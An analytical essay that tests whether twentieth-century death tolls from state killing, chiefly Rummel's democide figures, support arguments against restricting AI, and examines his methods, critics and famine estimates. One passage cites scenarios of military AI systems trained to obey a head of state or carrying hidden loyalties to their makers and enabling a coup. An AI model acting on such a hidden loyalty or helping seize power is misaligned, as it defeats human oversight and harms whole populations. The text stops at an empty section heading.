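# Twentieth-century state killing and non-state attacks as base rates for AI risk

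## What the comparison claims

Governments killed far more people in the twentieth century than terrorists did. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered 262 million people in that century, while terrorist attacks kill thousands of people in a typical recent year. Some writers on artificial intelligence cite this gap when they criticize AI safety proposals. Many of these proposals limit access to capable models so that criminals and terrorists can't use them to design a disease or break into a power grid. The writers object that such limits would leave the strongest AI with governments, whose record is worse.

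In its simplest form, the argument starts with a list of names such as Mao and Stalin, each with millions or tens of millions of deaths attributed to them. It then turns to alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to do what someone intends, and to the question of whose intentions the systems will carry out if that work succeeds.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, covers the history most fully. It attributes over 100 million deaths in less than a century to totalitarian regimes, including those from the Holocaust, the Ukrainian famine, the Great Leap Forward (Mao's drive to industrialise China) and the war crimes of Imperial Japan. Foreign enemies, resistance at home and trouble over the succession brought such regimes down in the past, but 80,000 Hours argues that AI could weaken all of these checks. A state far ahead in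 AI could defeat its rivals, watch its own people closely enough to stop resistance from forming, and leave an AI system in charge after the dictator dies. 80,000 Hours also warns that international bodies with the power to stop people misusing dangerous technology would concentrate power, and that a totalitarian movement might capture them. Still, it puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime below 1%, based on a calculation it calls highly simplified.

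Other writers start with the dangers of restricting AI. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, describes a future in which the best models are available only to groups rich enough to train them or ruthless enough to steal them. "Historically, large power differentials have led to violence and subservience of whole societies," the essay warns. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects "wannabe despots" to abuse any rules that rely on terms like "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk", which can mean whatever a government wants. An administration could call a model manipulative for criticising its tariffs, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

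None of these texts contains the whole argument, so anyone who wants to test the comparison has to combine steps from several of them. Patel gives no death tolls, and 80,000 Hours does not compare its figure of 100 million with the death toll from terrorism.

### Two dangers and four premises

The comparison is between two ways in which people could do great harm with AI. (AI systems that act against everyone's intentions are a separate worry, and the death tolls do not bear on it directly.)

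AI misuse is the use of AI by individuals or non-state groups to cause serious harm. For example, a small group might design a pathogen with a model's help and then release it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post that leans towards restriction, describes a worse variant in which the attackers release two pandemics at once. The post calls such a weapon "offense-dominant" because this attack costs much less than preparing a country for several pandemics at a time.

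AI-enabled state abuse is the use of AI by a government, or by people who have captured one, to kill or repress those under its control. Patel estimates the cost of one possible instance, using AI to monitor every surveillance camera in the United States. The country has about 100 million of them, and no agency has the staff to watch them. If a model looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, it would process about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. At 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which a model reads its input) and ten cents per million tokens, monitoring all the cameras would cost roughly $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to $300 million two years later. The monitoring itself kills nobody, but it becomes abuse in the sense used here when the government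 uses the results against its opponents.

The example came out of a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to the Hoover Institution, the department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk.

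The clause about people who have captured a government also matters. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes military AI systems trained to obey a head of state rather than the law, and others with a hidden loyalty to the leaders of the company that built them. Either kind could carry out a coup with hardly any human soldiers.

With the two dangers named, the argument has four premises:

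1. States killed many times more people than non-state attackers did.
2. The two categories are cleanly separable.
3. The past ratio between them is a fair guide to a world with advanced AI.
4. Restricting access to AI moves risk from the non-state category to the state category.

Even without the premise about restriction, the argument supports the claim that AI under a state's control is likely to kill more people than AI in private hands. It needs that premise to support the further conclusion that governments and AI companies should be wary of keeping powerful models away from the public.

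The claim about past killing requires only a ratio that stays large however one settles the disputes about counting. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long forum essay, sorts the deaths from mass violence since 1800 by the kind of actor responsible. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% (153 million), authoritarian regimes for 30% (76 million) and democracies for less than 3%. That leaves something like 7% for actors outside any government, or about thirteen deaths by governments for each death by anyone else. Dividing Rummel's total by the deaths from a century of terrorism, at a few thousand a year, would give a ratio in the hundreds. The two calculations differ in the years they cover, whether they include wars, and whether "non-state" means terrorists or every armed group without a government. Published lists also treat famine differently. 80,000 Hours includes the Great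 Leap Forward, most of whose victims starved, whereas the fanaticism essay leaves out famines that it classes as accidental. So "many times more" could mean thirteen times or several hundred, and the later steps depend on which it is.

Separability requires a line between state and non-state that can be drawn before looking at the totals. Max Weber defined a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. This definition is a common starting point, and the libertarian Mises Wire uses it in its own case against state power. But many killers are hard to classify under it, such as a rebel army that governs a province for years or a militia that kills with a ministry's quiet approval. AI could add odder cases. The groups that *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warns about might become more powerful than any state without being one, and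 executives who used their company's AI to seize a government would go from being private misusers to being a state. Separability can survive some cases like these if reclassifying them does not change the ratio much.

### Which past cases count

Using past killings and attacks to estimate the risk from advanced AI requires a reference class and a base rate. A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates the frequency of a future event. A base rate is how often the event occurs in that class, or how many deaths it causes, per unit of time, per person or per actor. A total alone is not a base rate, because it has no denominator. For example, democracies' share of the deaths is under 3% partly because there were few democracies for much of the period. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, counts none before 1849 and 91 today. A base rate would divide the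 deaths democracies caused by the years of democratic rule.

Expected harm is probability times deaths. An attack that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this year and would kill 10,000 people has an expected harm of 100 deaths. A catastrophe that has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill 10 million has an expected harm of 1,000. The rarer event is ten times worse on this measure, and people who worry about extreme outcomes often reason this way.

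The comparison counts only deaths, because those are what the historical lists record, and this leaves out a good deal of other harm. The fanaticism essay gives the example of North Korea, whose government has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades while most of its 26 million people live in misery. Expected deaths are also too narrow a measure for anyone who thinks, as 80,000 Hours does, that permanent totalitarian rule could be as bad as extinction.

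The past ratio is a fair guide only if AI changes the danger from states and from non-state groups in roughly the same proportion, or shifts the balance in favour of the conclusion. If AI frees rulers from needing their citizens, as some writers argue, the past would understate the danger from states. It could also understate the danger from small groups. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that such groups could do little harm in the past unless they controlled a state, and that powerful technology can "decouple capacity for harm from state control". A ratio from before any such decoupling might be a poor guide to the years after it. A commenter on the forum post about offense-dominant weapons disputes how far this could go, arguing that a handful of people may one day be able to hurt the strongest powers but will never defeat them.

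The comparison faces what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the event in question may have a different frequency in each. John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. *By what metric do you judge a reference class?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on one toe. The questioner asks which of these facts should decide the class used to predict what Josh will do, and warns that people can almost always pick a class that gives the result they want.

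Philosophers used to treat the reference class problem as a difficulty only for the theory that a probability is a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the other main accounts also face it, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief or as a physical tendency, and that the versions that avoid it give no useful guidance about what to expect. His partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on something. "The chance that this government kills, given that it is a state" and "the chance that this government kills, given that it is a democracy" are then different quantities that do not contradict each other, so there is no puzzle about which is the true one. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which number to act on.

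A government of the 2040s that holds fair elections, has nuclear weapons and runs very capable AI could be classed with all states or only with democracies. States are responsible for more than nine-tenths of the deaths in the fanaticism essay's data, but the toll for democracies is far smaller. The estimate of risk therefore depends heavily on which class is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments in general begin a mass killing once in every 500 years of rule, and democracies once in every 5,000. The chance that this government begins one within fifty years is then about 10% based on the general record and about 1% based on the democratic one. If such a killing takes a million lives on average, the expected harm is about 100,000 deaths in the first case and about 10,000 in the second, before considering any effect of AI.

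The base rate depends on whether a government is compared with all states or only with nuclear powers. Only about ten states have ever had nuclear weapons, and the record begins in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, after the famine and purges of the 1930s, and China tested its first in 1964, after the Great Leap Forward. Both governments' worst years therefore count in the record of states but not in the record of nuclear powers. There is no complete history of any government that runs very capable AI.

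Combining the descriptions gives a narrower class but leaves fewer cases. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Nuclear-armed democracies are a narrower class than states, and arguably a more relevant one, but there have been only a handful of them, too few to give a reliable frequency. More data of the usual kind would not help much either, because the arrival of advanced AI is an individual case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, as an insurer does, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

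*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also sorts the deaths it counts by motive, and attributes 69% of them (174 million) to fanatical actors, in and out of government. Totalitarian regimes killed nearly 80% of those 174 million people, so sorting by motive overlaps heavily with sorting by actor. But sorting by motive suggests keeping AI from fanatics, whether or not they hold office, rather than from states.

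### How restriction is supposed to move the risk

The premise about restriction is a claim about cause and effect. Keeping powerful AI from the public has to lower the probability of misuse (otherwise there is nothing to move) and raise the probability of state abuse. For the argument to count against restriction, the added expected harm also has to exceed the harm avoided:

added chance of state abuse × deaths from it > reduction in the chance of misuse × deaths from it

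A large gap in deaths makes this condition easy to meet. If a catastrophe caused by a state would kill a hundred times as many people as one caused by a private group, a restriction that cuts the chance of misuse by one percentage point does net harm if it adds more than a hundredth of a point to the chance of state abuse. The historical death tolls therefore support the case against restriction, because they make even a small shift of power towards governments look dangerous.

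In its profile on power concentration, 80,000 Hours accepts that both effects could be real. The risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. But more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Patel thinks governments hardly need new powers, citing two laws that the Pentagon invoked against Anthropic. One is a 2018 provision meant to keep Huawei components out of military hardware, and the other is a 1950 statute passed to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War.

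Open Forum's *Balance of terror* objects to equating safeguards with authoritarianism. It proposes "responsible, judicious regulation by accountable and elected governments" instead of releasing powerful AI with few or no safeguards. If this view is right, restricting AI need not add much to the risk of state abuse, at least where voters can remove the government. Patel is unconvinced by appeals to elections because an elected leader can also order mass surveillance.

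Someone can accept the premise in full and still want restriction. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* predicts that the American and Chinese governments will end up with a joint monopoly on the strongest AI, and that everyone else will live at their mercy. The post considers this necessary and "probably ok". It argues that cheap, enormously powerful weapons would sooner or later let a few people destroy the world, in which case the ratio of past deaths would no longer describe the danger.

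## Democide: Rummel's definition, method and totals

The figure of 262 million comes from one scholar, Rummel, who spent eight years reading about government killing almost every day and found that no existing word covered all of it. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. That definition includes some acts that kill no one, such as taking a group's children away, but excludes killing people for their politics. In *Definition of Democide*, Rummel coined the word "democide" for what he wanted to count, "the intentional government killing of an unarmed person or people".

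### What counts as democide

Rummel modelled democide on murder in ordinary criminal law, which covers both planned killings and deaths caused by wanton disregard for life. His example of the second is a mother who lets her baby die of malnutrition.

Rummel applies the same rule to governments. A death counts if officials meant to kill, whether they targeted people for their race, class, politics or speech, were filling a quota of executions, or aimed at noncombatants in a war. It also counts if officials showed a "reckless and depraved disregard for life". This clause covers deaths from hunger, cold and overwork in labour camps, deaths during forced deportations, and deaths in a famine in which officials withheld aid. The deaths of camp prisoners count even if nobody in Moscow wanted them, and Rummel notes that deaths on the way to the camps deprived the regime of labour. The clause greatly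 increases the totals. Soviet camps alone account for 39 million deaths in his tables, nearly a quarter of his original world total.

Killings by private groups also count as democide if a government approved or knowingly ignored them, as with the death squads in Guatemala and El Salvador. Killings by rebels and warlords who govern the territory they have conquered count too.

Rummel does not count soldiers killed in battle or armed rioters as victims of democide. He also leaves out executions for crimes that most countries treat as capital, such as murder or treason, unless the government invented the charge. An execution for telling a joke about the government is democide even if a court ordered it. Civilians who die in an attack on a military target are excluded too. If bombers hit a munitions plant and kill people living nearby, Rummel counts those as war deaths. He does the same when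 a bomb hits a hospital because of a navigation error, unless the crew or their commanders were reckless about the risk.

### The bombing of German and Japanese cities

City bombing is a good test of whether Rummel applies this definition as strictly to democracies as to dictatorships. Criminal law has no close equivalent of an air raid, so he turns to the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. Protocol I of 1977 requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives. It classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if the attacker treats several separate military targets in a city as one big target. By that standard, the fire-bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were democide. Rummel kept such raids on his list after a colleague wrote to him in distress at seeing them there. He also counts the largely British blockade that starved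 German civilians during and after the First World War.

Rummel applies a rule from 1977 to raids from the 1940s. One could object to this, but he answers that it doesn't matter whether a country signed the treaties. That seems fair enough for his purpose, since he is classifying deaths rather than judging legal guilt.

A harder problem is that the definition depends on the attacker's real aim, and governments lie about this. According to Rummel in *20th Century Democide*, the online version of his book's opening chapter, British ministers told the House of Commons that the bombing of German cities was aimed at military targets. The actual policy was to attack working men's homes, and it stayed secret until long after the war. Anyone who believed the official account in 1943 would have excluded most of the deaths from that bombing. The same problem could arise for any recent war whose archives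 are still closed.

### From published estimates to a single number

Rummel (1994) explains in *Death by Government* that he based his totals on figures other people had published, and did no archival research or counting of graves for them. He collected over 8,100 figures according to the online text, or almost 8,200 according to the printed book. They come from more than a thousand sources and cover 219 regimes or groups.

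Rummel wanted the lowest and highest figures anyone had put forward, so he deliberately looked for sources from both friends and enemies of each government. These included communist publications on American atrocities in Vietnam and official Iraqi statistics on the deaths of Kurds. He did not believe these sources, and he says his bibliography contains items "that no self-respecting scholar would normally list".

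For each government, Rummel sorted the figures by type of killing, such as executions, prison deaths and disappearances, and reduced each type to a low and a high estimate. He then added the lows to get a low total for the government and the highs to get a high total. The method rests on the hypothesis that the true total lies between these two sums. This can hold even if the range for a single massacre misses the true number completely.

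Within the range, Rummel used his judgement, rather than an average, to choose what he called a prudent middle figure, based on his reading of the events and the work of specialists writing in English. For communist China, his range is 6.0 million to 102.7 million, with a midpoint of about 54 million, but he chose 35.2 million. For the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, he gives a range of 600,000 to 3 million and chose 2 million. His world total is the sum of the middle figures.

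Rummel's totals look far more precise than he believed they were. His book's first chapter is called "169,198,000 Murdered". Colleagues urged him to round, and he sometimes did, but he kept the long numbers in his tables so that readers could trace them through the appendices. He tells readers to treat the figures as "fundamentally nothing short of wrong" and says he would be amazed if later research came within 10% of them. Even for the Holocaust, where researchers had worked with the surviving Nazi documents for more than 45 years, he found that the best estimates of the number of Jewish victims still differed by 41%.

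Rummel's largest estimates are also the most uncertain. In *61,911,000 Victims*, he gives a range for the Soviet Union of 28.3 million to 126.9 million, and calls both ends highly unlikely. Much of the spread comes from the labour camps. For the Second World War, he assumed 9 to 12.3 million prisoners at a time and a death rate of 10% to 28% a year, which gives roughly 6 to 18 million deaths in four and a half years. He concedes that his results are "undoubtedly invalid" in the strict scientific sense.

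A threefold uncertainty in the number of state killings matters when calculating the ratio of state to terrorist killings. Rummel did not think it mattered morally, because nobody can feel a difference in evil between the murder of 20 million people and the murder of 60 million, and he may be right. He puts the world total for democide from 1900 to 1987 at almost 170 million people and says it could conceivably be near 360 million.

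### How 169 million became 262 million

The count in *Death by Government* stops in 1987, so it misses the killings in Bosnia, for example. Extending it to 1999 brought the total to 174 million. The much larger jump came in 2005, and a note on the summary page of Rummel's website, also titled *20th Century Democide*, sets out the sum:

174 million + 38 million (China) + 50 million (colonies) = 262 million

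The 38 million died in Mao's famine of 1958 to 1962, which Rummel had previously left out because he did not count it as murder. The 50 million died under colonial rule, for which his earlier figure was 870,000. A third of the 262 million total therefore depends on two decisions he made after the original project was over. Writers quote both 262 million and 169 million as Rummel's total, but the two figures count different sets of deaths.

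### Totals by type of government

Rummel began the project to test a theory that democracies are less violent than other governments, and the result he cared about most was his breakdown by type of regime. The figures below are his middle estimates for 1900 to 1987, before the later additions. The last column is the share of its population that an average regime of each type killed per year.

| Type of regime | Killed (millions) | Share of total | Killed domestically (millions) | Population killed per year |
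|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.0 | 1.2% | 0.2 | 0.01% |
| Authoritarian | 28.7 | 16.9% | 26.1 | 0.21% |
| Totalitarian | 138.0 | 81.5% | 103.2 | 0.40% |
| Groups with no identifiable regime | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.5 | not given |
| World | 169.2 | 100% | 129.9 | not comparable |

Communist governments account for 110 million of the totalitarian deaths. Four regimes (the Soviet Union, communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China) account for 128 million, or three-quarters of all deaths in the table.

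Almost all the people democracies killed were foreigners. Of the two million deaths in Rummel's count, only 159,000 were people killed by their own governments, and he attributes about 90% of those to Spain, India and Peru, which he calls marginally democratic. He attributes 816,000 deaths to the United Kingdom, about 40% of the total for all democracies. Most of these came from the blockade and the bombing of cities. His count also includes massacres of Filipinos during the American conquest, deaths in British concentration camps in South Africa, and French killings in Algeria.

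This matters for AI-enabled state abuse, which concerns people under a government's control. The German and Japanese civilians bombed by Britain and the United States were not under those governments' control, whereas Filipinos and Algerians were under colonial rule. The relevant figure for democracies is therefore between 159,000 and two million, a tiny share of the total in either case. Their share of the enlarged total of 262 million might be larger, because some of the colonial powers were democracies at home.

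Rummel also calculated a low and a high estimate for each type of regime. His lowest estimate for totalitarian governments exceeds his highest for authoritarian governments, and his lowest for authoritarian governments exceeds his highest for democracies. If these ranges are sound, the order of the three types holds no matter how wrong the middle estimates are.

### The Yugoslav test

The historian Tomislav Dulić examined the ranges most closely, using Yugoslavia. It is a useful case because the calculation is short enough to follow.

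In *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide*, Rummel estimates the toll of Tito's communist government by adding up categories of victim, including alleged collaborators, Croats, prisoners and ethnic Germans. Many victims belong to more than one category, so simple addition would count them twice. He had no data on the overlap and had to guess. For the Croats, he assumed that the other categories already contained 75% of them in the low estimate, 50% in the middle one and 25% in the high one. For the camps and prisons, he assumed death rates of 1%, 2.5% and 5% a year until 1955, halved them for the next ten years, and applied the same overlap percentages to the result. The sum came to between 585,000 and 2,130,000 deaths, and the middle figure in his summary table is 1,072,000. The three published estimates he found of the regime's total were all below his low figure, but two covered only part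 of the killing and the third had no stated basis.

Other parts of the calculation are even weaker. One author claimed that the Chetniks, Serb guerrillas who fought both Tito's Partisans and the Croatian fascists, had murdered 500,000 Croats. Rummel noted that the author did not justify or explain this number, found no other figure close to it, and thought it improbable. He still used it as his high estimate, and he set his middle estimate, which went into his total for the country, at a fifth of it.

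Rummel checked the result against estimates of all Yugoslav war deaths, which ran from 1.6 to 2.0 million. His own middle and high sums for battle deaths plus wartime killings by all sides were much larger, and he suggested that the published war toll might have missed some of the killing. He then projected the 1941 population forward to 1965, subtracted the actual population, and found that his total for war and murder fitted within the shortfall. But such a shortfall includes children who were never born, as he acknowledges, so a death toll can fit within it and still be far too high.

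Yugoslavia's official war toll of 1.7 million has a similar flaw. It seems to have started as an estimate of total population loss, including births the war prevented, which people later mistook for a count of the dead. Demographers who reworked the census data in the 1980s put war deaths at about one million. Rummel's low estimate for wartime democide in Yugoslavia is 1.23 million, which excludes soldiers killed in battle. If the demographers are right, the true democide toll is below his whole range, and the bracketing hypothesis fails in this case.

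Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, also compared Rummel's estimates with demographic research from the former Yugoslavia. He concluded that the middle figures for Tito's mass killings were much too high and conflicted with Rummel's own data on the population deficit. He blamed Rummel's sources, many of which he described as hearsay or unscholarly claims by highly biased authors.

Dulić also attacked the assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel each other out. Errors do cancel if they are independent and fall on both sides. If a hundred massacres each killed 10,000 people and the estimates miss by about 3,000 in random directions, the sum of one million will typically be off by only about 30,000, or 3%. If every estimate is 3,000 too high, the sum is off by 300,000, or 30%, and adding more massacres does not reduce the percentage. Exiles and enemies of a regime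 have reason to exaggerate the death toll. The possible errors are also lopsided, since an estimate cannot fall below zero but can be ten times too high. Dulić thought the assumption especially doubtful where the high and low estimates are far apart, which is also true of the Soviet and Chinese cases.

In *R.J. Rummel*, the peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch (2017) writes that Rummel, in his reply, thanked Dulić for contributing to research on democide but dismissed his overall claims because Dulić had dealt with only part of the period that the Yugoslav figure covers. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) answered that he had quoted Rummel or used Rummel's own data, and that Rummel could have offered his own figures for the shorter period if he thought the comparison unfair. Dulić added that Rummel had avoided the main point, about judging the quality of sources.

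Dulić seems to have the stronger argument. The complaint about dates could justify counting some of the Yugoslav deaths, but it doesn't justify using a baseless number in the calculation because it is the highest available. Dulić wrote that his result would apply to other countries if Rummel used similar sources for them, and he left open whether a thorough revision would give significantly different results.

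### Do the figures lean high?

Barbara Harff, a political scientist who compiled her own data on genocide, wrote in a 1996 review that Rummel nearly always chose numbers skewed towards the highest guesses. Taken literally, this is not quite right, since his middle figures for China and the Soviet Union are both well below the midpoint of his range. But as the Yugoslav case suggests, a figure below the midpoint can still be much too high if the top of the range comes from wild claims.

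Twenty years later, Harff recalled the charge without pressing it again and defended much of the work. She argued that few killers keep accurate counts of their victims and that some of the countries in the data no longer exist. Researchers comparing some 190 countries can't expect precision and don't need it to find patterns. She had also become more critical of country specialists who attack global datasets, since case studies are often scarce or dubious themselves. She credited Rummel with reporting ranges.

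Harff also defends the breadth of the concept. By her figures, counting the Holocaust strictly as genocide gives about 5.5 million victims and leaves out the Soviet prisoners of war whom the Nazis starved. Some scholars denied that the Khmer Rouge had committed genocide, because killers and victims mostly belonged to the same ethnic group. Rummel's definition avoids both problems. His totals exceed other people's partly because he counts more kinds of death.

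Her discussion of Cambodia supports him only partly. She calls his estimates consistent with those of others, given how much he includes. Yet she lowered her own estimate of between 1.9 and 3 million after reading a CIA demographic study with an estimate of 1.2 to 1.3 million. Most estimates now fall between about 1.5 and 2 million, so Rummel's 2 million for the Khmer Rouge is at the upper end. His estimates seem to be more accurate where the killing was recent and survivors could talk to researchers.

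### Stalin after the archives opened

Later evidence has damaged Rummel's figures most for the Soviet Union. He published his Soviet volume in 1990, before historians could work freely in the Soviet archives, and he doubted that even open archives would settle the number. Gleditsch reports that one reviewer, Geoffrey Swain, criticized Rummel for using no Russian-language sources and for treating all secondary works as equally valuable. Swain also objected that some who died in the camps were common criminals or Nazi collaborators. This last objection fails because, under Rummel's definition, a government that starves a convicted thief to death has committed democide.

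The secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, the worst years of the Great Terror. Camp records show roughly 1.6 million deaths in the labour camps and colonies under Stalin. With executions in other years and deaths during deportation, the recorded toll excluding famine is a little over 3 million. The records are incomplete, partly because camps sometimes released prisoners who were about to die, which kept their deaths out of the statistics. Most scholars now hold Stalin's regime responsible for 6 to 9 million deaths, including those from the Ukrainian famine.

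Rummel's figure for Stalin is 42.7 million, counting only Soviet citizens. Much of the gap comes from the number of prisoners he assumed. He put it at 9 to 12.3 million during the war, but the records show a peak of about 2.5 million in the camps and colonies, around 1950, not counting people exiled to remote settlements. Applying even a correct death rate to a population several times too large gives a toll several times too large. Different definitions can't explain a gap this wide, since camp deaths and executions count under any definition.

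Rummel attributes to Stalin 42.7 million of the 61.9 million killings he counts for the Soviet Union. If Stalin killed 9 million people and the rest of the count is correct, the Soviet total falls to about 28 million, almost exactly the low estimate Rummel called highly unlikely. If Stalin killed 6 million, the total falls below Rummel's range.

### Other totals for the century

Rummel's total is hard to compare with other compilations because hardly any two of them count the same deaths. In *Twentieth Century Book of the Dead* (1972), Gil Elliot estimated roughly 100 million deaths from human violence, including deaths in war. Harff and Ted Robert Gurr counted no more than 16 million deaths in genocides and political mass murders between 1945 and the late 1980s. Rummel dismissed their figure as a gross underestimate because it was less than half of the 35 million deaths he attributed to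 communist China alone. But he chose 35 million from a range that begins at 6 million, so the comparison doesn't show that Harff and Gurr were wrong.

The forum essay on ideological fanaticism implies about 255 million deaths from mass violence. Its closeness to Rummel's 262 million is a coincidence, because the essay counts deaths since 1800 and treats famine differently.

### What holds at the lower figures

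Cutting only the two largest disputed figures, Stalin's to 9 million and communist China's to the bottom of Rummel's range, lowers the world total in the 1987 table from 169 million to about 106 million.

Rummel's claim that governments murdered more people than died in battle still holds, but the ratio falls from the "six times as many" he gives with the 262 million figure to about three times. Totalitarian governments still killed the most people, about 75 million, against 29 million for authoritarian governments and two million for democracies. His ranking of individual killers does not hold up. At 9 million deaths, Stalin falls well below Hitler, to whom Rummel attributes 21 million, rather than leading the list "by far" as Rummel wrote.

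These disputes barely affect the gap between killings by governments and killings by everyone else. In the original table, governments killed 326 people for every one killed by groups with no identifiable regime, a category in which Rummel includes international terrorists and domestic guerrillas. After the cuts, the ratio is still about 200 to 1. Even if every government figure in the table were ten times too high, the ratio would be more than 30 to 1.

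The ratio is much more sensitive to the small non-state total. Rummel attributes 3.5 million deaths to Mao's guerrillas before they took power in 1949, and he counts these as government killings because the guerrillas ruled territory. Counting them as non-state killings instead would lower the ratio from 326 to about 41, a far larger change than removing 63 million deaths from the records of Stalin and communist China would make.

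## When famine deaths count as state killing

In 2005 Rummel added 38 million deaths from Mao's famine and 50 million from colonial rule to his world total. Whether they belong there depends on how many people died and on what officials knew and intended.

### What changed Rummel's mind

Rummel had always blamed Mao's policies for the famine. The Great Leap Forward forced peasants into communes, local officials who feared missing their quotas reported huge harvests, and leaders in Beijing exported grain they believed was surplus. In Rummel's original account, Mao was misled, and the party began importing food once investigators reported mass starvation. Rummel therefore thought scholars who called the famine mass murder were using the term sloppily.

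Rummel changed his view after reading *Mao: The Unknown Story*, a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. In an email published as *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China*, Rummel (2005) wrote of Mao and the famine, "He knew about it from the beginning. He didn't care!" He now believed that Mao had tried to take even more food from the peasants until a meeting of 7,000 party members overruled him.

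The email reclassified the famine as state killing, which raised the count from zero to 27 million, Rummel's own estimate of the toll. It also replaced that estimate with Chang and Halliday's, which added another 11 million. Rummel's earlier total for China already included 10.7 million killings between 1959 and 1963, apart from the famine. Famine tolls usually cover everyone who died early, including prisoners worked to death and villagers beaten by militias, so adding the two figures probably counts some people twice.

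Historians' evidence supports only part of what Rummel came to believe. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) describes how, in late autumn 1958, Mao condemned the overwork and starvation of peasants. So he knew about the starvation early on, but he objected to it. In July 1959 he clashed with his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the Great Leap Forward at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao then revived the Leap and began a harsh campaign against "rightists".

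Mao's most damning remark came in March 1959, when he said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein (2013), reviewing the document collection *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reads this as hyperbole. Shortly afterwards, Mao was worrying about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. In Bernstein's account, he essentially forgot about the problem from late that summer. In October 1960, he was shocked by a report from Xinyang, a prefecture where hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people.

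In *Great Leap into Famine*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2011) argues that "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" differ from knowingly starving millions. I think reckless miscalculation fits the record better than Rummel's description does. But Rummel's definition of democide covers reckless disregard for life, and Mao had seen what the Leap did to food supplies before he punished people for criticising it. Rummel could have counted many of the deaths on that ground without claiming that Mao knew everything from the start.

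Rummel's estimate of 50 million colonial deaths has much weaker support. He concluded from Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* that he had missed the Congo Free State, the private colony of the Belgian king, whose agents forced villagers to collect rubber. In notes hosted by the University of Hawaii (2001), he listed estimates of the Congo's losses from 3 million to 21.5 million. He later settled on 10 million. He also reasoned that forced labour must have killed people in every other colony that used it, and put the toll for all of colonised Africa and Asia at "something like 50 million". He gave no colony-by-colony breakdown of the other 40 million.

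Even the Congo figure is uncertain. Hochschild's 10 million is an estimate of population loss between 1885 and 1920, so part of it falls before the twentieth century. Nobody had counted the population in 1885, and a fall in population also reflects epidemics and fewer births. Millions may well have died under colonial forced labour, but Rummel's 50 million is a guess. Without it, his total is 212 million.

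### How to estimate a famine's toll

Most famine tolls are estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected at the normal death rate. Researchers subtract the normal death rate from the rate during the famine and multiply the difference by the population.

According to Bernstein, China's death rate was 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957 and 25.4 per 1,000 in 1960. With a round population of 600 million, the excess for 1960 alone is:

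(25.4 − 10.8) ÷ 1,000 × 600 million = 8.8 million

The result changes a great deal with the assumed normal rate:

| Assumption | Normal rate per 1,000 | 1960 rate per 1,000 | Excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates are correct | 10.8 | 25.4 | 8.8 million |
| Normal rate was higher | 15 | 25.4 | 6.2 million |
| Normal rate was much higher | 20 | 25.4 | 3.2 million |
| A third of deaths went unrecorded in both years | 16.2 | 38.1 | 13.1 million |

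Raising the normal death rate doesn't always lower the estimated toll, as the last row shows. If officials missed many deaths in 1957, they probably missed many in 1960 too, and correcting both years raises the estimate.

Much of the dispute over the historian Frank Dikötter's estimate of at least 45 million deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine is about the normal death rate. Dikötter raised an earlier estimate of 32.5 million by about half because party archives reported more deaths than local histories did. But the archives didn't separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, so he had to assume a normal death rate and chose 10 per 1,000. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda calls this implausibly low. China's death rate was probably about 25 per 1,000 just after the revolution of 1949, and he doubts that the communists could have cut it that far in less than a decade. In a population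 of 600 million, raising the assumed normal rate by 1 per 1,000 lowers the estimate of famine deaths by 600,000 a year.

Published estimates range from 16.5 to 45 million, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Ó Gráda gives the range among specialist demographers as 18 to 32.5 million. Rummel's 38 million is above that range, while his earlier 27 million was well inside it.

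Estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933 range from 5 to 10.8 million, including 2.6 to 3.9 million in Ukraine and 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) attributes the disagreement to poor data, including unregistered deaths.

### Four degrees of responsibility

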